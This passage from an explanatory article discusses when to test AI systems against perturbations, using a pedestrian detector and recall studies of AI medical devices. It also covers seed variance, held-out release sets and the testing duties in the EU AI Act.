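Suppose a test of the camera in low sun takes three weeks, and replacing the camera takes two weeks now or 40 weeks after production begins. On average, the test saves time if the chance of finding a fault that requires replacing the camera is above 3/38, or about 8%. If the only possible repair is retraining, which takes two weeks now and three weeks later, the test never saves time. These figures are invented, and they leave out any harm a late discovery might cause on the road. By this reasoning, the first tests should examine the camera, the data and the limits of the domain rather than the fine details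 of one network.

### Whether fewer faults reach users

Researchers could measure whether early testing reduces failures in use by randomly assigning similar projects to test perturbations either from the start or only before release, with the same total budget. They would count failures per mile or per patient under the same reporting rules. If 10% of products normally had a serious failure and early testing halved that share, the study would need more than 400 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No such study appears to exist, and few companies would let an outsider decide when they test.

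The nearest evidence comes from medical devices that use AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) studied 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 60 of which had a total of 182 recalls. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for factors such as the type of manufacturer. Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. More testing before release might have found these faults, but the 43% may overstate how often recalls come early, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall.

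Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker association in a largely overlapping set of 903 devices. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjusting for other characteristics, they estimated that a typical device's risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may be no difference. The kind of device may explain part of the unadjusted gap, because products that combine software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone.

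Ren and colleagues also recorded whether each device had a study from when its developers were designing and training the model, which is closer to early testing. Of the 91 devices with such a study, one had a recall, compared with 42 of the 812 without. If these studies made no difference, there would still be about a 6% chance of at most one recall among the 91. This is a promising hint that early testing helps, but the reason may instead be that careful manufacturers both publish more studies and make better products. Development studies also don't necessarily test perturbations.

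Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm too, since a company that monitors its product closely may recall it sooner. Studies of what happens to patients would be more informative, but they are rare, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

### The case against testing too early

Early in a project, the operating domain is still changing. A team could spend a month simulating snow for a city that the company later drops from its plans. The ISO draft allows developers to adjust the domain during development, and each adjustment can make some earlier results irrelevant.

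The network will change too, and underspecification makes this a serious objection. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, two networks from the same training procedure will differ by more than

1.96 · √2 · σ ≈ 2.77σ

only about 5% of the time. For ResNet-50 on pixelated images, this comes to almost 7 percentage points. A team that changes its training method and sees an improvement of 4 points may therefore have done nothing more than change the seed. Ginjala and colleagues use the same formula to decide when a difference between two speech recognisers is worth interpreting, and *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues for including variation between seeds when researchers compare models for medical images.

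Early tests also give a team more time to tune the network to them. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of the pedestrian detector, each with a true miss rate of 5% when there are drops and glare, and tests them on 500 pedestrians against the 4% threshold. Each version has about an 18% chance of passing by luck. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 98%. Versions tested on the same frames will share many of their errors, which lowers this figure, but even if nobody cheats, the best version's score will still tend to be better than its true performance. Gu and colleagues make the broader point that benchmarks shape how developers train and optimise models.

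Teams usually respond by repeating the same tests on every version and keeping a separate set of recordings for the release decision. Repeating the tests shows whether a new version has lost an ability that an older one had. The separate set corrects for choosing a version that passed by luck. On 500 new pedestrians, that version would again have only an 18% chance of passing. This protection weakens if the team looks at the results, changes the network and uses the set again, so a long project needs fresh recordings. Some of the perturbations in the final set should also differ from those in training.

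Training several copies with different seeds partly solves the retraining problem. Averaging the results of five copies of each version would reduce the 7-point margin for pixelated images to about 3 points, although five training runs may be too expensive for a large model. Comparing the copies also helps to locate a fault. If five copies of the pedestrian detector all miss between 12% and 14% of people in fog, the cause is probably something they share, such as the camera or a lack of foggy training frames, and the next version is likely to have the same problem. If three copies miss 2% and the other two miss 12%, a good detector can be trained on the data, but the training procedure does not reliably produce one, so the developer has to test every retrained version before trusting it.

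### Testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act leaves much of the timing of tests to companies. According to the text of the law on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, companies must test high-risk AI systems "as appropriate, at any time throughout the development process", and always before release. They must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Testing in real-world conditions is optional.

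These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The European Parliament (2026) says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place. Cars come largely under separate vehicle-approval rules, so the article would probably not apply directly to the pedestrian detector.

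Even for the systems it covers, the article does not require a held-back test set or several seeds. The words "as appropriate" also allow a company to do most of its testing shortly before release, when the camera and the training data are hardest to change.
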